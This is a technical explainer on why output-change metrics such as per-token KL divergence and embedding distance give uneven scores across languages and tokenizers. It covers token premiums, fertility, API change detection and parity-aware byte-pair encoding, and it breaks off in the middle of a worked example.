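# Why output-change metrics fail to transfer across languages and tokenizers

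## What an output-change metric is and what it means for one to transfer

An output-change metric measures how much a language model's output differs between two conditions, such as before and after an update. Developers use these metrics to check that an update has not changed more than they intended, and outside auditors use them to detect unannounced updates. Acting on a measurement requires a threshold, which people usually choose using English text.

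Suppose a developer has an old and a new version of a model, and a set of English prompts with a Swahili translation of each. The developer runs both versions on every prompt, scores how much the output changed, and averages the scores by language, getting 0.03 for English and 0.06 for Swahili. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, only Swahili sets off the alarm. The update may have changed the model's Swahili more than its English, or the metric may give higher scores for Swahili regardless of how the model changes. In the second case, the alarm is little evidence that the update affected Swahili more. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the metric counts.

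### Tokens and bytes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into these tokens. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. As Silfverström (2026) explains in *The Nordic token tax*, this procedure starts from single characters, finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large body of training text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare ones stay in fragments. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which has about 200,000 entries, *meeting* is one token, while its Swedish counterpart *mötet* takes two, *mö* and *tet*.

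Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on computers, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer can represent any text, if necessary one byte at a time. *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) reports that this happens in ordinary use. GPT-2 needs three tokens for the common Japanese character meaning "to say", and for more than half of all such characters.

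The same content therefore takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. Researchers express this as fertility, the average number of tokens per word, or as a token premium, the number of tokens a text needs divided by the number its English translation needs. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured token premiums of up to 10 for Amharic. Swahili uses the same unaccented letters as English, so each letter takes the same number of bytes, but its words can still break into more tokens if they were rare in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary.

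An update can also replace the tokenizer. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the same input produced 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content.

### Token-level divergence

At every position in a text, the model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a score $z_v$, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

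$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

The logarithm of such a probability is a log probability, or logprob for short. To compare two versions, the developer gives both of them the same text and looks at the probabilities they assign at each position $t$. If $p_t$ comes from the old version and $q_t$ from the new one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between them is

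$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, the old version might give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new version 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token contributes $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.6) \approx 0.108$, the second contributes $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.3) \approx -0.081$, and the third contributes nothing. The total is about 0.027 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 0.039 bits with logarithms to base 2. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters, so swapping old and new changes the result to 0.029 nats.

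Averaging this number over all positions gives the KL divergence per token. It is the most common token-level divergence, meaning any output-change metric computed token by token. A cruder one is the share of positions where the two versions rank different tokens first.

Both versions have to be given the same text, because if each generated its own answer, their contexts would no longer match once the answers differed. They also have to share a vocabulary, because the sum pairs each token in one version with the same token in the other. That pairing no longer holds after a change of tokenizer.

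A small value can mislead for two reasons. First, when the versions are nearly identical, rounding error can exceed the difference between them. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), tests on a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens found that calculations from 16-bit probabilities were off by at least 1% on more than 96% of tokens. Calculating from the logits instead removed the error. Second, an average can hide where the divergence occurs. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a model and its 3-bit copy differed most at positions where the copy wrote words such as "Wait" and "But", which open a new line of reasoning.

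That 3-bit copy was made by quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Judging compressed models is one of the main uses of KL divergence. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this use on 28 compressed versions of one model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and 41 of another (Devstral Small 2), measuring divergence mainly on WikiText, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Across all versions of each model, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. For these versions, divergence tracked how many answers flipped between right and wrong, but it was a poor guide to whether the flips were improvements.

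The region near the original ended at a divergence of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. A score of 0.05 was therefore inside that region for Qwen but outside it for Devstral, even though both models were given the same English text.

### Embedding distance and similarity thresholds

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, and a token-level metric will count every difference. Embedding distance tries to get around this. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two answers, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and the distance is usually one minus that:

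$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. Distances between real texts rarely cover the whole range, because many encoders give most texts vectors that point in broadly similar directions (anisotropy). This effect may be stronger in one language than in another.

The method suits tests of sensitivity to rewording, where the developer keeps the model fixed and varies the prompt. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave older models sets of prompts with the same intent but different phrasing, then measured the distance between the answers. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.64 for GPT-2 Large. When the researchers repeated the measurement with three encoders, the ranking of the models stayed the same,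 but the scores shifted somewhat from one encoder to the next. A threshold tuned with one encoder therefore needs rechecking with another, even in the same language.

A similarity threshold turns either kind of score into a yes-or-no decision. A developer might treat two answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9, then report the share of prompts that fail. This share is easy to read, but it leaves out how much the answers changed. Cosine distances in English could rise from 0.02 to 0.08 without any failures, while a smaller rise in Swahili, from 0.09 to 0.11, would make every prompt fail.

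### Watching a model behind an API

Many users reach a model only through an API, and the provider can swap or alter the model without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

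Some APIs return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to monitor 189 endpoints (each a single model at a single provider) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" as the prompt and requested one token back. They averaged each returned token's logprob over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

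This difference is never exactly zero, because requests share hardware with other traffic and the logprobs vary even when the model has stayed the same. The values a metric takes when nothing relevant has changed are its null distribution, and a score has to exceed them to trigger an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues required a score above 1.0 that was also at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's own recent average, and found 37 suspected changes. One of them, at the provider Chutes, looks like a mistake. The tokens on the list changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer. The token-level metric therefore registered a large change in a model that may have behaved just as before.

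The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues works without logprobs. It searches for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely output, so that even a slight change to the model breaks the tie. The score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability. If two tokens each appear half the time and later only one appears, the distance is 0.5, which the monitor used as its threshold. Over 23 days on 53 endpoints, it found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

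In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole answers instead of first tokens and found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Their basic test assumes a shared vocabulary. They had to compare answers character by character when models had different tokenizers, and the test then detected fewer compressed or watermarked models.

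The developer with the Swahili prompts can't use any of this to decide where to put a threshold. The letter "x" isn't specific to any language. Gao and colleagues did draw Wikipedia prompts from English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, but they pooled all five languages into one test that gave a single result.

### What transfer means

A metric transfers from one language to another if equal changes in behaviour receive equal scores, and if a single threshold gives similar error rates in both. The second condition involves two rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged or harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of changed or harmful cases that it flags. For a score $S$, a threshold $\tau$ and a language $\ell$,

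$$\mathrm{FA}_\ell(\tau) = P(S > \tau \mid \text{harmless}, \ell), \qquad \mathrm{D}_\ell(\tau) = P(S > \tau \mid \text{harmful}, \ell)$$

A threshold chosen on English transfers to Swahili if both rates are about the same in Swahili as in English. Whether "harmless" should mean "unchanged" depends on how the metric is used. An API auditor wants to detect any change, while a developer who has just retrained a model expects some changes and cares about the harmful ones.

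A metric can meet one condition without meeting the other. If bad updates tend to do milder damage in Swahili, a metric that scores every change correctly will still catch fewer of them at the English threshold. Conversely, two languages can have matching error rates by chance at a threshold of 0.05 and very different ones at 0.10.

The condition on equal changes is also harder to check, because checking it requires a measure of behaviour other than the metric being tested. Accuracy on the same questions in several languages is the usual candidate.

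### Why scores differ between languages

The table uses invented scores to show three ways Swahili scores could be higher or less informative than English scores. The English threshold is 0.04.

| | Harmless updates | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01–0.03 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Swahili, calibration failure | 0.05–0.09 | 0.12–0.20 |
| Swahili, sensitivity failure | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02–0.09 |
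| Swahili, larger real change | 0.01–0.03 | 0.15–0.25 |

In a calibration failure, the scores still separate harmless from harmful updates within Swahili, but the whole range has shifted, so the English threshold flags every harmless Swahili update. A Swahili threshold of 0.10 would fix this. In a sensitivity failure, the two ranges overlap so much that no threshold works, and the developer needs a different metric. This could happen if an encoder represents Swahili so poorly that it gives answers with opposite meanings nearly the same embedding. In the last row, the metric is working properly. Harmless updates score the same as in English, and harmful ones score higher because they did more harm in Swahili.

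The developer's two numbers, 0.03 and 0.06, fit more than one of these rows. Scores for known harmless updates in each language would narrow down which row applies.

Real differences of this kind do occur. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) compressed small models to 4 bits and tested them on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 65.5% to 61.2% in English and from 49.2% to 42.0% in Swahili. Qwen 3.5 4B barely changed in English (66.0% to 66.2%) but dropped from 29.9% to 23.0% in Swahili. A metric that gave both languages the same score here would miss this difference. English is not always the least affected, since Gemma lost slightly less in Hindi than in English. The task matters too. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Qwen lost 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili but only 1 point on questions originally written in Swahili.

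Translation shows the same unevenness. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), 4-bit compression lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on COMET, a measure of translation quality, by 7.7 points from Bengali into English and 0.3 points from French. The loss of some tokens may contribute. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) counts the tokens that a compressed model can no longer produce. In a multilingual Qwen vocabulary, 3,827 of these tokens belonged to some language's script, and only 266 of those were Latin.

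An output-change metric can rise much more in one language than in another even when task accuracy falls by nearly the same amount in both. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits and measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English and 3.49 in Korean, or 0.30 and 1.25 extra nats per token, so the increase in nats was about four times as large in Korean. Yet accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean.

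This is weak evidence of a calibration failure in the metric, because guessing alone gets 25% on four-option questions and Korean had almost no room left to fall. As a share of the margin above guessing, English lost 58% and Korean lost 88%. By that measure Korean did change more, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4.

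## Measuring how finely a tokenizer splits each language

A token-level metric is measured once per token, so before comparing Swahili with English, the developer needs to know how many tokens each language uses for the same content. The developer can count them with only the tokenizer and some parallel text (the same content in several languages), without running a model.

### Why some languages end up in smaller pieces

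Byte-pair encoding counts pairs across all languages together, so most of its merges (the pairs it joins) come from the languages with the most training text. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) sampled a million web sentences in 11 languages, in the same proportions as a large web corpus. English supplied 604,793 of the sentences and Lao 236. A pair that appears once in every Lao sentence is therefore still rarer than a pair that appears in one out of a thousand English sentences. As a result, English gets tokens for whole words, while much of Lao is split almost into single bytes.

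Byte-level tokenizers also need merges just to form the letters of non-Latin scripts. An English letter is a token from the outset, while a three-byte Lao letter takes two merges to become one. Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) point out in *MoTo* that the intermediate tokens still take up room in the vocabulary, although they serve mainly as building blocks. Meanwhile, Google's Gemma 2 has six vocabulary entries for variants of *hello*.

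Most tokenizers also cut text into word-sized chunks before any merging, and merges can't cross the cuts. A widely used rule from GPT-4's tokenizer splits English contractions at the apostrophe, including the *'d* of *I'd*. In Turkish, the same rule turns *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey") into *Türkiye*, *'d* and *e*, which cuts the suffix *-de* in half. Turkish also builds words by stacking suffixes, so each word form is rare and less likely to get its own token.

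A larger vocabulary splits a language into fewer tokens only if the extra entries are in that language's script. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, examined how six tokenizers split Ukrainian legal terms. The word for "responsibility" takes four tokens in Llama 3.3 and eight in DeepSeek V3, although both vocabularies have about 128,000 entries.

### Fertility, premiums and the Gini coefficient

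For a text in language $\ell$, let $N_\ell$ be the number of tokens, $W_\ell$ the number of words and $b_\ell$ the number of UTF-8 bytes. Fertility $F$, the token premium $P$ and the byte premium $B$ are then

$$F_\ell = \frac{N_\ell}{W_\ell}, \qquad P_\ell = \frac{N_\ell}{N_{\text{en}}}, \qquad B_\ell = \frac{b_\ell}{b_{\text{en}}}$$

Fertility depends on what counts as a word. The Swahili *ninakupenda* means "I love you". If a tokenizer cuts it into four tokens and the English into three, fertility is 4 in Swahili and 1 in English, but the token premium is only 4/3. In general,

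$$\frac{F_\ell}{F_{\text{en}}} = P_\ell \cdot \frac{W_{\text{en}}}{W_\ell}$$

so dividing one fertility by another overstates the premium of languages with few, long words and understates it for languages with many short ones.

Chinese has no spaces between words, and Thai uses spaces to separate phrases, so counting "words" by spaces would give both languages far too high a fertility. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) counts characters for these scripts instead. Gemma 3 has a fertility of 0.37 tokens per character for Thai, or nearly three characters per token, while OpenAI's gpt-oss has a fertility of 1.3 tokens per word for English. The two numbers have different units, and Gubler recommends comparing tokenizers only within a language.

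The token premium doesn't depend on words, but it can go wrong in other ways, such as unknown-token collapse. This happens when a tokenizer can't represent a script and replaces whole stretches of text with a single "unknown" token. Tucano, a tokenizer built for Portuguese, does this to as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts. The resulting count is low because the tokenizer has discarded the text, and Camara leaves those cells blank. Byte-level tokenizers don't have this problem.

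Translations of the same text also differ in length. Camara ran two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through one tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15. A gap of a few hundredths between two languages is therefore weak evidence that the tokenizer splits one more finely than the other.

Even text that looks identical can produce different token counts, because Unicode can store an accented Vietnamese letter as one character or as a base letter followed by separate accents. Camara's Vietnamese premium is 1.47 under Qwen 2.5's tokenizer but 4.07 under DeepSeek-V3's and 4.45 under GPT-4's, probably because the source text used separate accents. Most tokenizers leave such sequences unchanged, but Qwen 3's first joins them into single characters, according to Altıntaş and Raffel, and Qwen 2.5's may do the same.

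The byte premium involves no tokenizer, so it isolates the cost of the encoding. In a comparison of 99 languages that Lee and colleagues cite, the worst case was 3.5. If $k_\ell$ is the average number of bytes per token in language $\ell$, the two premiums are linked by

$$P_\ell = B_\ell \cdot \frac{k_{\text{en}}}{k_\ell}$$

The second factor comes from the vocabulary. The byte premium doesn't reliably predict token counts, because a good vocabulary can offset an encoding that uses many bytes, and a poor one can split even a compact encoding into many tokens. The premium doesn't measure content either, since a three-byte Chinese character can carry the meaning of a whole English word.

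The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, condenses all the languages into one number. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the average number of tokens per sentence in each of $n$ languages, and $\bar{c}$ the mean of these costs. The coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of languages and scales the total:

$$G = \frac{1}{n^2\,\bar{c}} \sum_{i<j} |c_i - c_j|$$

For token counts of 30, 45 and 75, the pairwise gaps are 15, 30 and 45. The gaps sum to 90 and the mean count is 50, so $G = 90/(9 \cdot 50) = 0.2$. If the counts are equal, $G = 0$. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, advises computing token counts per line of parallel text, because counts per byte would also reflect differences between encodings.

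Doubling every language's token count leaves $G$ unchanged, so a tokenizer that cuts all languages into tiny pieces can score well. Lee and colleagues found this with MYTE, an encoding based on morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). Its Gini coefficient was 0.086, against 0.220 for ordinary byte-pair encoding, but it turned the same training data into 269 billion tokens instead of 72 billion. The coefficient also doesn't show which languages need the most tokens, and its value depends on which languages are in the set.

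### Counting tokens on parallel text

A measurement that avoids most of these problems goes as follows:

1. Take parallel text in every language of interest, preferably translated by people. FLORES+, a common choice, has a test portion of 1,012 aligned sentences.
2. Convert all of it to the same Unicode form.
3. Tokenize it, leaving out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Decode the tokens again and check that the original comes back.
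4. Add up the tokens for each language and tokenizer, and divide by the English total under the same tokenizer.
5. Resample the sentences to get a confidence interval, and repeat the count on text from the domain where the metric will run.

In step 4, the order of adding and dividing matters. Suppose two English sentences take 2 and 20 tokens and their translations take 6 and 30. The ratio of the totals is 36/22, or 1.64. Averaging the two sentences' ratios, 3 and 1.5, gives 2.25, because the two-token sentence counts as much as the 20-token one.

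Step 5 matters because rankings carry over between domains better than values do. Ovcharov measured six tokenizers on Ukrainian news and Ukrainian Wikipedia and found the same order on both, but GPT-4o's tokenizer went from 2.45 to 2.83 tokens per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared FLORES with news text in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of results, yet the figure for Yoruba rose from 1.85 to 2.05. Rankings are enough for choosing a tokenizer, but correcting a score for sequence length requires the value for the kind of text being scored.

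### Measurements since 2023

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content. According to figures quoted by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4's tokenizer used 1.9 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, 2.5 times as many for Vietnamese and 11.7 times as many for Burmese. OpenAI has since moved to a vocabulary twice as large, o200k_base, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 use, and most of these premiums have fallen, though by different amounts.

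How many more tokens a language takes than English depends heavily on the tokenizer. For an August 2026 audit, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel had 120 English items about debugging Python, from short error messages to small tutorials, translated into five languages. Bengali took an average of 1.56 times as many tokens as English under GPT-4o's tokenizer, 4.50 times under Qwen2.5-7B's and 4.44 times under Mistral-7B's. These averages probably understate the premium for ordinary Bengali, since the translations kept Python's error names in English. Among the short phrases, the average was 1.65 overall and 2.11 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script.

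The same audit found that Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest premium of the five languages under GPT-4o's tokenizer, at 2.37. Yoruba marks tone with accents and puts dots under some letters, and these combinations may be rare in the text used to build the vocabulary. The Yoruba translations were machine-generated and only lightly checked, whereas two Bengali speakers reviewed the Bengali ones. But Camara's count on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was also higher for Yoruba (3.14) than for Bengali (1.69), so Latin script doesn't guarantee a low premium. Under Qwen2.5's and Mistral's tokenizers, however, Roy and colleagues found higher premiums for Bengali, Hindi and Tamil than for Yoruba.

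The table compares three studies of o200k_base. Camara and Roy and colleagues compared token counts, while Somide's "premium" is one fertility divided by another.

| Language | Camara: token counts, human rights declaration | Roy and colleagues: token counts, Python tutoring | Somide: tokens per word, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.69 | 1.56 | – |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.72 | – |
| Tamil | 2.31 | 2.09 | – |
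| Swahili | 1.42 | – | 1.54 |
| Zulu | 1.62 | – | 2.26 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | – | 1.35 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | – | 7.36 |

The two studies that counted tokens agree fairly well except on Yoruba. Somide's figures differ more, in the direction predicted by the formula for fertility ratios. Zulu's fertility ratio is higher than its token premium because Zulu expresses a lot in each word, while Yoruba's is lower because Yoruba has many short words. The texts also differ, so word length may not explain the whole gap. A developer who treated Somide's figures as ratios of sequence length would conclude that Zulu sequences are longer than Yoruba ones, but in Camara's counts they are about half as long.

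Comparing two tokenizers on the same language is safer, because the word counts cancel out. Somide's figure for Amharic falls from 9.68 under GPT-4's tokenizer to 7.36 under o200k_base and 2.47 under Gemma 4's, so the newest of these has removed most of the gap. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, the average for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, dropped from 9.26 to 3.24. After that upgrade, a per-token score would therefore cover far fewer steps in Amharic, regardless of any change in answer quality. Tokenizers have improved much less on N'Ko, a West African script. Its figure is between 8.6 and 8.9 under ten of Somide's eleven tokenizers, and 5.96 under Qwen 3's.

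The same pattern is milder in European languages. Ovcharov averaged six tokenizers over parallel text and found 1.23 tokens per word in English, about 1.5 in Spanish and French, and 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. Greek ranged from 2.29 with Llama 4 to 5.73 with Qwen 3. English doesn't always need the fewest tokens. On Camara's text, Chinese needed 0.90 times as many tokens as English under Qwen 2.5 and 0.84 times as many under DeepSeek-V3.

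### Fertility and accuracy

If models reliably gave worse answers in finely split languages, a developer could treat high fertility as a warning sign for the model's quality as well as for the metric. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this link with multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For each combination of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a line predicting accuracy from fertility. All 50 slopes were negative; 24 were significant at the 5% level, and 12 remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. The steepest line, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, showed accuracy falling by 18.5 percentage points for each extra token per word. DeepSeek R1's line on global facts was nearly flat.

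All fifty slopes are negative, but the regressions reuse the same languages, so this is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be. Confounding is a bigger problem, because a language with little text online gets few merges when the tokenizer is built and also gives the model little to learn from. Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

Somide found almost no correlation (0.039) between premium and average accuracy for GPT-4o across 15 African languages. Wolof had a low premium (1.52) and the lowest accuracy (37.0%), while Amharic had by far the highest premium and scored 59.3%, close to the middle of the group. Somide attributes accuracy to the amount of training data, and the premium to script and word structure. GPT-4o also showed one of the weaker links in *The Token Tax*, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Only one of its five slopes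 there was significant, and none survived the correction. With 15 languages, Somide's result is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

Separating the tokenizer's effect from the data's requires training models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and Raffel did this with models of about a billion parameters, giving each of 21 languages its own vocabulary of 8,000 entries. Accuracy rose in 18 of them compared with a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The better tokenizers also fit more text into the same number of training tokens, so part of the gain may still come from data.

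Earlier experiments that Meister reviews also suggest that the tokenizer matters, but that fertility is a poor measure of its effect. In 2021, Rust and colleagues replaced a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language and saw improvements on nearly every task. In 2024, Ali and colleagues trained models that differed only in their tokenizers, and fertility did not reliably predict which would do better. Lesci and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 that is more directly relevant to output-change metrics. They found that representing a string as one token instead of two raised the probability a model assigned to it by a factor of up to 17.

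This evidence doesn't support inferring that a model is bad at a language because the premium is high, or good at it because the premium is low. Making that inference about Wolof would be a serious mistake.

### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

The developer of a new model can reduce the differences at the source. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, keep the usual algorithm but change which merge it makes next. Before each merge, the algorithm tokenizes a small parallel text with the vocabulary so far and finds the language that needs the most tokens per line. It then takes the most frequent pair in that language's training text, adds it to the vocabulary and applies the merge to every language. If $\mathrm{CR}_\ell$ is the number of lines per token in language $\ell$, the aim is to find the list of merges $m$ that solves

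$$\max_{m}\ \min_{\ell}\ \mathrm{CR}_\ell(m)$$

whereas ordinary byte-pair encoding maximizes compression over all the text at once. Only the small text for choosing the language has to be parallel. Once the vocabulary is finished, the tokenizer works like any other.

With 30 languages and 128,000 entries, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while average fertility rose from 3.99 to 4.08. To look for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models and tested them in 22 languages. Accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, with most changes within the margin of error. These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The models used a hybrid version, which makes the first half of its merges in the ordinary way and is less equal across languages, with a Gini coefficient of 0.015 in the 30-language comparison. Several scores were also close to chance,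 which would make a loss hard to see. In Bengali, for example, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

Lee and colleagues tested the full version independently and found clearer drawbacks. They used 11 languages, a vocabulary of about 90,000 entries and models with 1.5 billion parameters. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.220 to 0.028, but encoding the same training data took 14% more tokens, and training took 28% longer. English made up about 90% of the training sentences, so even a slightly longer encoding of English would add many tokens to the total. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2% on an English sentence-completion test and from 28.4% to 26.2% on science questions. The other languages didn't clearly gain. Average accuracy on a multilingual test of cause and effect fell from 61.0% to 58.7%, and translation scores fell in both directions.

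The languages also became less equal as the vocabulary grew, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.021 at 45,000 entries to 0.029 at 135,000. The algorithm helps whichever language is worst off, but it doesn't prevent English token counts from falling faster than those of the other languages, as they did here.

None of this helps with an existing model. As Camara notes, a model's tokenizer is frozen together with its embeddings (here, the input vectors that represent each token), so replacing the tokenizer means relearning the embeddings. Anyone monitoring a released model has to measure its premiums and work with them.

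## Computing token-level divergence when sequence lengths differ

Splitting a language into more tokens can raise or lower its divergence score, depending on how the developer combines the per-token values. An average tends to fall as more predictable tokens are added, while the chance of finding at least one difference grows with every token.

### From positions to a score

Both versions can read either an existing document or an answer that the old version wrote. In the second case, the developer feeds the old version's answer to the new one and records what the new one predicts at each position, which is called teacher forcing. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a compressed copy this way. Over 15 prompts, the copy's top choice matched the original's at 6,407 of 6,531 positions, or 98.1%.

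At each position $t$, the developer calculates $d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$. The logits should keep the precision in which the model produced them. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, converting a model's logits to a coarser 16-bit format before the calculation changed the reported divergence of 8-bit models by 31% to 124%. Many calculations also include only the most likely tokens to reduce the work; Helcig and colleagues use the top ten. The omitted tokens usually have little probability, but they have more where the model is unsure what comes next, which may happen more often in languages with little training data.

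A text of $n$ tokens now has $n$ values. The developer can add them up, average them or keep only the largest:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t, \qquad M = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad X = \max_t d_t$$

On English text, the choice of summary statistic hardly matters. Nikolić and colleagues tried the mean, the median, and the 90th and 99th percentiles on their 28 compressed versions of Qwen, and each had a rank correlation with benchmark scores between −0.69 and −0.75. But all of those versions were run on the same text with the same tokenizer, so the number of positions never varied.

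The sum has the clearest meaning, because of the chain rule for KL divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to whole answers $y$, and let $y_{<t}$ be the part of an answer before position $t$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The divergence over whole answers is thus the expected sum of the divergences at each position, for answers written by the old version. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that summing the exact divergences along sampled answers gives an unbiased estimate. This estimate's variance is never higher than that of the simpler method, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. On a text that neither version wrote, such as a Wikipedia article,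 the sum measures how far the two versions' predictions differ along that text, but it doesn't estimate the divergence over whole answers.

### Predictable tokens and the average

Suppose the old version of a model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the new version gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If each word is a single token, the divergence at that position is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.020$ nats. If the tokenizer instead splits each word into three tokens, and the first token identifies the word, both versions predict the other two tokens with near certainty. The three divergences are then about 0.020, 0 and 0. Their sum and maximum are still about 0.020, but their average drops to about 0.007.

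There is good evidence that a model's predictions barely change at predictable tokens, at least in English. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, the divergence between a model and its 3-bit copy rose with the original model's uncertainty at each position (rank correlation 0.92). The texts were answers to math problems, so the result does not show how predictable the later pieces of a Bengali word are.

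The same problem affects perplexity in *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025), which looks for false statements by comparing how surprising each word is to models trained on different languages. Each model has its own tokenizer, and averaging over a word's tokens would give lower perplexity to models that split the word into more pieces, because the second half of a word is easy to guess from the first. The paper therefore groups tokens by word and keeps the highest perplexity in each group.

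A developer could also take the maximum KL divergence within each word, or add up the values, which keeps all of the divergence. Creo and colleagues argue for the maximum based on how models predict text, but their results can't confirm that choice. Across 14 languages, the overlap between their marked passages and those of human annotators was around 0.3, about the same as if they had marked every word as false. The overlap was lowest in Mandarin (0.126). Chinese has no spaces for grouping tokens into words, although that may not be the reason.

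How much the average falls also depends on where the tokenizer cuts words. The Swahili *ninakupenda* ("I love you") is made of *ni* ("I"), *na* (present tense), *ku* ("you") and *penda* ("love"). If the tokenizer cut the word between these parts, each piece would be a real choice, and an update could shift any of them. Other tokenizers split single letters. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports 13.6 tokens per word for Odia, a language of eastern India, with Qwen3-8B's tokenizer and 16.8 with Llama-3.1-8B's, which is close to one token per byte. Every Odia letter starts with the same byte in UTF-8, so the start of a letter is easy to predict and the real choice comes in the later bytes.

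### The same update at three sequence lengths

This example uses invented divergences. A sentence takes 20 tokens in English. Its Bengali translation takes 31 tokens under a tokenizer with a token premium of 1.56, and 90 under one with a premium of 4.5. Roy and colleagues measured premiums of about this size for Bengali with the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. An update adds 0.4 nats of divergence to the sentence in all three cases, and the alarm threshold is 0.01 nats per token.

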